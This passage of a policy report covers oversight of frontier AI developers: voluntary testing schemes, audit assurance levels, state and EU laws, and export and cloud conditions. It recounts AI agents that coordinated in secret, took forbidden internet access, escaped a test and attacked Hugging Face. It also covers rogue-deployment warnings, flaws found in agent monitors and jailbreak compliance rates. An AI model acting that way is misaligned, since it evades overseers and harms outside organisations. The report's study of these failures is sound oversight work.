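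These developers could afford almost any security consultant, but they cannot buy classified intelligence on which foreign services are trying to steal from them, or a check of their staff against government records. Like the vetting of chemical site staff for terrorist links, such help would be valuable even to a rich holder.

But no public record shows which developers have received such help, which have turned it down, or whether anyone has offered it to the smaller ones. GAO, by contrast, could count the 14 hospitals that refused new alarms. The help also depends on small agencies. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

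### Whether the schemes cover most of the danger

The table is reassuring if danger rises steeply with capability, because the companies that matter most take part in voluntary schemes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that The Next Web credits with finding thousands of serious software flaws, including previously unknown ones in every major operating system and web browser. A less capable model could not have found as many. The leading models can also cause harm without being stolen, as when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

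A more worrying interpretation is that the schemes cover the best-protected weights and miss those that anyone can download. Whether this is right depends on how much more dangerous the leading developers' models are than the downloadable ones.

Suppose the danger of a model is 10 for each of the three leaders, 5 for Meta and xAI, and 2 for each of the other seven developers, for a total of 54. The five companies with CAISI agreements account for 37, or 69%. Suppose also that the chance of serious misuse is 1 in 10 for a closed model and certain for an open one, and that Mistral and the five Chinese developers count as open. Multiplying danger by the chance of misuse gives a total risk of 16.2, and the same five companies account for 3.7 of it, or 23%.

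| Assumption | Risk of a leader's model | Risk of an open-weight model | Share of risk from CAISI's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger alone | 10 | 2 | 69% |
| Danger × chance of misuse | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 23% |
| The same, but leaders ten times as dangerous | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 71% |

With these chances of misuse, CAISI's members account for half the risk only if a leader's model is about 20 times as dangerous as an open-weight one. The numbers are invented, and the percentages are upper limits because they assume that CAISI can examine everything its members do. They still show why two people can disagree about whether the same membership list is good news.

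The disagreement is partly about timing, because open models lag behind closed ones. If an open-weight developer matches today's best model in seven months, testing that model now gives the government up to seven months' warning of what anyone will be able to download. That warning could be very valuable for defending against hacking. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a limited group of partners, and software companies can use such a period to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. A few months help much less against biological weapons, because human biology can't be patched like software and new vaccines or stockpiles usually take longer to prepare.

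The schemes therefore seem to cover most of the danger from the newest models, but much less of the danger that has already spread. For hacking, the newest models may account for most of the danger. This is less certain for biology, where an older model could remain dangerous for years if it crossed the threshold at all.

### Thieves and copiers

No scheme can enrol someone who has stolen a model, because a thief will not sign a code or invite an auditor and may be impossible to identify. In the formula for the share of risk covered, a theft adds a holder whose enrolment is always zero, while the company that lost the weights remains enrolled.

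Model weights have leaked in two well-known cases, both times through people the developer had trusted with access, though neither model was especially dangerous. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

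When several developers hold similar models, the least protected one matters most. Suppose two of the three leaders each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a given year and the third has a 20% chance. Over three years, the probability of at least one theft is

1 − (0.95⁶ × 0.8³) ≈ 62%

Making the two better-protected companies completely secure would lower this figure only to 49%, while bringing the third up to their standard would lower it to 37%. Security assistance should therefore go first to the least secure of the leading developers, but it is difficult to identify that developer from public evidence. That developer might also consider its security good enough, as the hospital with the blood irradiator did.

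A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These figures are Anthropic's own, and developers disagree about how much such copying contributes to Chinese progress.

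Distillation passes on abilities more reliably than safeguards, because the copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. If the copier then publishes its model's weights, people who never dealt with the original developer gain some of the original model's ability. Better security on Anthropic's servers would not prevent this, because the copiers used the same service as paying customers. Developers can look for suspicious accounts and share their findings with one another, but a determined copier can open new accounts.

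## What outside examiners see at participating AI companies

A developer that signs every voluntary scheme can still decide how much of its work outsiders examine. It usually gives them one model for a few days or weeks before release, so they can test whether the model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They learn much less about the models the company keeps for its own use, how it trains its models, how well it guards their weights, or how it decides that a model is safe enough to release.

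These omissions could greatly reduce the share of risk covered. In the earlier example, the companies with CAISI agreements accounted for 69% of the danger. If CAISI's tests reached only half of each company's danger, coverage would fall to 34%.

### What outside testing covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as it stood in December 2025. Most testers had only the access of ordinary users. A few could test a model before release, but rarely for more than a few weeks. Those with non-public information mainly looked for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and for a tendency to deceive. Developers negotiated the terms privately and could influence what testers examined, when, and what they published.

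Some developers also hire firms to audit their ordinary computer security, a well-established service. Outside checks on the protection of model weights are much less developed. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety and security culture.

Outside examiners can make "abstraction errors", in which they are right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. A developer might control its public model well but have a riskier internal one, loosen a safety filter after the test, or protect its public service but leave the model weights exposed. The same problem arises when a state shows reviewers a power station but keeps its plutonium store closed.

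### Four levels of assurance

To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions.

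| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some of the model's inner workings, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
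| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models in full, records of computing use, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

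Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1, where auditors take most of a company's statements on trust. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until at least 2027 even with large early investments.

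Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The leading developers could easily afford this. Under the joining model, exposure would probably deter them more than the fee.

Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside testers, and Google used them but disclosed less about it. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside pre-release testing of Chinese models. They warn that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the burden while the public remains exposed to those with the weakest safeguards. Their framework is designed for closed models, and only part of it applies to open-weight ones.

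Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But their low rating of current practice also covers their own organisations' work, which makes the rating more credible.

### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders a smaller role. The Forum, whose members are leading developers, says outsiders can confirm a company's own tests, use different methods to check its conclusions, or supply expertise it lacks. The developer decides when and how deeply to involve them. The Forum says they should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for trade secrets such as training data and weights.

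The Forum gives several reasons for this caution. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without agreed technical standards. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power and may reveal trade secrets. A detailed description of a model's safeguards could also help someone bypass them.

The security concern is reasonable, because an examiner that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

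But a developer that decides what information is necessary can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Even an honest developer may misjudge which of its activities is most dangerous, and outsiders can't ask about a model they don't know exists.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was by then taking part in several voluntary schemes.

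OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how it discovered what its agents were doing. Agents that it meant to keep separate began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and also saw that agents had accessed the internet, which was forbidden. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation into a related failure, but the managers in charge did not realise what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests.

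OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Hugging Face had therefore stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Neither company discovered the attack through a voluntary testing scheme.

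OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running it on these tests. OpenAI itself estimates, with hindsight, that the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. If the estimate is right, it suggests that the main failure was in where the company used its safeguards.

Outside testing before release had not covered this activity either. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. By coincidence, OpenAI's agents first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services that same day. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), only about 5% of the agents in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

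OpenAI also ran the internal tests without many of the safeguards in its public products. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. An outside tester could therefore have described the public product accurately and still given little warning of the attack.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had received before. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. It expected these to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

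The attack supported that general warning. But METR had made its assessment before OpenAI began the training runs that produced the research model, and it did not plan to repeat the exercise until late 2026. Meta took part even though it had no agreement with CAISI, so a company that avoids a government tester may still admit a private one.

### What OpenAI showed the reviewers

After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. It also gave them the agents' messages and let them question nine researchers.

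This access let them establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No outsider could have found this out alone. METR estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it. The account of who noticed the agents, and when, therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped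 validate its understanding.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires complete records, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. At OpenAI, METR had extensive records and interviews but could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

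The reviewers had too little time to read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. The three reviewers spent six days on site, a total of 18 person-days. INPO's inspection of a single nuclear station takes about 200 person-days, with 20 people each working ten days.

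METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted an omission. It stood by its findings but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Any examiner that depends on invitations faces the same pressure.

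### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI promised a similar arrangement.

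Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work as an independent evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that the designs could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

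Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

On paper, METR's arrangement goes beyond AAL-1 because it is continuous and covers the company's practices as well as one model. It falls short of AAL-3, whose auditors could examine anything. Whether it reaches AAL-2 depends on how much METR verifies for itself.

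SE Gyges (2026) doubts that the arrangement can work, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority beyond what the company can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The evaluators lack the legal authority of the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei compared them.

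The objection that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, but METR can still be useful without it. Unlike INPO at Peach Bottom, METR can publish its criticism, which gives customers and governments a chance to respond.

OpenAI's progress is harder to see. Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no mention of an embedded team at OpenAI, but it does include a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in that system. A METR employee had found similar problems at Anthropic in March. Both tests covered the kind of safeguard that OpenAI was not using when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

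### The accord's auditors

The White House accord in principle extends outside scrutiny to all six corporate signatories. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A few weeks' testing of a single model might satisfy that wording.

The signatories had until the end of December to hire an auditor, so there were no audits yet to judge. The audits' value will depend largely on the standard the auditors apply and on who chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. With six signatories, an auditor that offended one could lose a sixth of this market. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the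 companies they audit.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

For now, an auditor would often have to measure a company against its own policy, which the company can change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling severe risks, used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

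Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. It also said that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments and others. These are serious reasons, because by pausing alone Anthropic might lose its influence without delaying dangerous models for long. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when a company is under the most pressure to neglect safety. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic followed its policy could have given it the same good report before and after the change.

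The new policy did give outsiders more to examine, because it introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. It recommends that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use its models, give them more detailed answer options and report other evidence that might give earlier warning of rapid progress.

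## Ways to reach AI developers that do not volunteer

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer stop outsiders from testing the model. Governments have tested models this way from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai), three Chinese companies that take no part in most Western schemes. A government that wants to examine anything a developer keeps private needs a law, a condition attached to something the developer wants, or another government's help.

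### Testing without permission

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, runs open-weight models on its own servers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and did not use Z.ai's service. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

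GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so the results understate what someone could get from a copy with that training removed.

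CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek were less favourable. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to check them independently. Anyone can do so by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests.

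Independent testing can also correct a developer's claims. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. In May 2026 CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and DeepSeek could not have prepared for the unpublished ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) focused on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The table shows how far two open-weight models trailed closed ones of similar ability.

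| Model | Overall ability (CAISI) | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Simulated network attack (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so defenders now seem to have less time to prepare. But it warned that the result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large advances of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

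Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched the best American models by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for those models. The two institutes tested the model jointly before the weights were public, when the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their tests.

However, looking only at the average can obscure a serious danger, because Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 1 in 10, an attacker who runs it seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). Repeated attempts can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the simulated network had no defenders, and failed attempts on a real network might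 raise an alarm.

### What a download leaves out

Testing published weights shows what a model can do, but not how well Z.ai guards its next model, who on its staff can copy that model, or whether the company uses a more capable model internally. No amount of testing published models would have revealed the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

The tests also come too late to prevent a release. CAISI can tell software companies what to defend against, but neither it nor Moonshot can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Capability tests also do not measure how many people use a model. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after its November 2025 release as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own.

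Governments can therefore test the published models of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Alibaba and Mistral without permission. Such testing reveals much less about Meta's closed models, which outsiders can test only as customers, and nothing about models that no customer can use.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

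The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it used less computing but is comparably capable.

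Three American states have their own laws. The newest is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling.

| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Revenue threshold for the main duties | Outside examination | Maximum penalty |
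|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, or designation | None | Commission may test | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | None required | $1 million per violation |

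California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. New York will begin enforcing similar rules in January 2027. Its legislators first weakened the law by cutting the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

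Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. An auditor checks every year whether the company complied. Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, although the company can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

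On paper, this covers much of what short pre-release tests miss. But the company writes the framework, so the auditor is again checking a company against its own promises. The company may also weaken those promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause.

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a theft of model weights qualifies only if it leads to death, injury or one of the act's large-scale catastrophes. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company would not have to file an incident report with Illinois unless the theft led to one of those harms. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

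California has tried to improve the supply of AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, the law sets out how these organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On that description, the laws make auditors easier to find and trust but do not oblige developers to hire them.

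### A capable developer with little revenue

Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, about a fifth of the $500 million that makes a developer "large" under the American state laws. Illinois would therefore require no audit or safety framework from Z.ai, even though the company made the most capable open-weight model of June 2026. If GLM-5.2 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Z.ai would have to publish some basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report critical incidents. But the Illinois act's fines of $1 million and $3 million apply only to large developers.

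CAISI also reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, revenue would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Z.ai would then become a large developer in January 2029, and its duty to hire an auditor would begin 90 days later, nearly three years after it released GLM-5.2.

New York originally used a better test for this purpose. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the law first covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. The revenue test that replaced it spares small companies paperwork, but it also excludes well-funded companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, an American developer, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without offering a product. Corporate groups are less likely to escape the law, because the revenue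 of affiliates counts. Alibaba and Xiaomi, for example, would far exceed the $500 million threshold through their other businesses.

The computing threshold can miss capable models too. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so

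6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek's newer models are larger, but any fixed threshold will miss developers that learn to train more efficiently or copy a stronger model's answers.

The EU can handle both problems better because its rules have no revenue threshold and the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. A €15 million fine would also be a substantial penalty for Z.ai, at about a sixth of its 2025 revenue.

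### A developer with no presence in the jurisdiction

A company cannot escape these laws by moving its headquarters. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day.

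Illinois defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. A Chinese company that posts a model's weights online, where someone in Chicago can download them, seems to fit that definition. Collecting a penalty would be hard, because the attorney general would have to sue a company with no staff or property in Illinois, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the judgment.

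A state could put pressure on the websites and cloud companies that distribute the model, but these laws do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that a company that only hosts or licenses somebody else's model does not count as a frontier developer. The EU requires a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives the Commission someone to contact. A company that wants no European customers can decline to appoint one, and withdrawing the model would not delete the copies Europeans already had.

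The laws are therefore strongest against companies that already take part in many voluntary schemes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They would add the most at Meta, which has joined fewer voluntary schemes but sells to customers in all these places. Even a weak law can help to find developers, as the chemical programme's compulsory questionnaire helped to find chemical sites. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed.

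### Conditions on things that developers want

A company that ignores a distant fine may still need customers, chips or insurance. Access to these could depend on meeting AI safety conditions, but most such conditions are still proposals.

| What a developer wants | Condition | Status | Developers it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Security checks on services that handle government data | In force | Those that do not sell to the government |
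| Cloud computing | Identity checks, reports on large foreign training runs | Proposed in 2024 | Those with their own data centres |
| Advanced chips | Export licences | In force | Those that have chips already or buy them elsewhere |
| Advanced chips | Security standards for foreign data centres | Issued and withdrawn in 2025 | The same |
| Insurance | An outside safety review | No general requirement | Those that can bear their own losses |
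| Protection from lawsuits | Certification by an approved body | In a 2025 bill | Those that courts cannot reach |

Government contracts are the easiest place to start. Cloud services that handle American federal data must already pass a security assessment under the FedRAMP programme. The assessment covers the service that agencies use, but may not cover the separate systems where a developer trains its next model. NIST has also announced an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI in federal procurement. The money is small for the leading developers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for $1, so they evidently value the relationship more than the revenue. DeepSeek has no such relationship to protect, and several governments have banned it from official devices.

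Every developer needs chips, including those in China, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. These controls limit how much computing a company can buy, but they do not reward it for better security. A January 2025 rule did offer foreign data-centre operators easier access to chips if they met security standards, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The American government also cannot attach new conditions to chips already in Chinese data centres. DeepSeek, for example, reported training V3 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy an earlier version of the export limits.

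The proposed cloud rule would have required American providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing it. Such reports could help identify unknown developers, which model tests and contracts cannot do.

Insurance gave INPO, the American nuclear industry's inspection body, much of its authority, but AI has no equivalent. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers would not cover the full risk. Insurers cannot put much pressure on developers by threatening to withdraw cover that is already limited, and they can hardly estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

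Legal protection would cost the government less. According to Pillsbury, California's SB 813 as introduced would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. If certifiers were lax, this defence could have led to adverse selection. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the final law as a framework for independent assessments.

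### Agreements between governments

Unlike the American government, the Chinese government can enter DeepSeek's offices. China already requires public chatbot services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules, in force since 2023, focus heavily on political content, but they mean that Chinese developers outside the Western schemes still answer to a regulator. The two governments could agree to have that regulator check for weapons and hacking risks too.

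The agreements so far are much more modest. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that on 25 September, after President Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

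Talking about incidents is useful because an attack by one country's AI agents could look like an attack by its government. But the dialogue, as announced, gave neither side a right to examine the other's developers. A deal on unreleased models would face the same problem that limited American access to Russia's weapons plants. An inspection thorough enough to find a hidden model might also reveal how to build it.

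A promise to test models before publishing their weights would be easier to verify. The American and Chinese governments could each download the other country's models, test them, and compare the results with those reported. A government that found a breach would be too late to recall the model, but it could still withhold something the other side wanted. Both have some reason to agree, since criminals can use a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones.

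### The case for staying voluntary

Speed is the best argument for voluntary schemes. METR's evaluators began work at Anthropic about a month after Dario Amodei promised to admit outsiders. Illinois's first compulsory audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the gap between open and closed models stays at four to seven months, open-weight developers will match the closed models of July 2026 long before those audits begin. A government could use voluntary access in the meantime, though this is no reason to delay legislation.

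Governments also lack expertise. CAISI has a small budget, and a state emergency agency will administer the Illinois act. The act partly addresses this by requiring developers to hire private auditors with technical experience of frontier models. But the same few organisations would be in demand everywhere, and each developer would choose and pay its own auditor.

Companies may also be less candid with someone who could get them fined, as the NNSA feared hospitals would be. Illinois offers some protection by exempting auditors' working papers and unredacted reports from its freedom of information law. The fines could still discourage ambitious promises, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and a vague framework is harder to break.

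Finally, developers might withhold products or move away. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. This was a real loss for users there. A threat to move headquarters is less convincing, because the laws apply to developers that have customers in a place, wherever they are based. Few developers would give up California, New York and Europe together to avoid publishing a safety framework, but the laws already do not reach developers with no customers in those places.

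### Whether rules discourage cooperation

The limited evidence from AI suggests that rules and voluntary cooperation can support each other. As the background-threat model predicts, most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice, which was backed by a binding law, the AI Act. But all of them had already made the Seoul commitments without such a law, so the Act may not have been decisive. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to CAISI's tests in May 2026, four months after California's law took effect, so that law evidently did not deter them, though it may not have encouraged them either.

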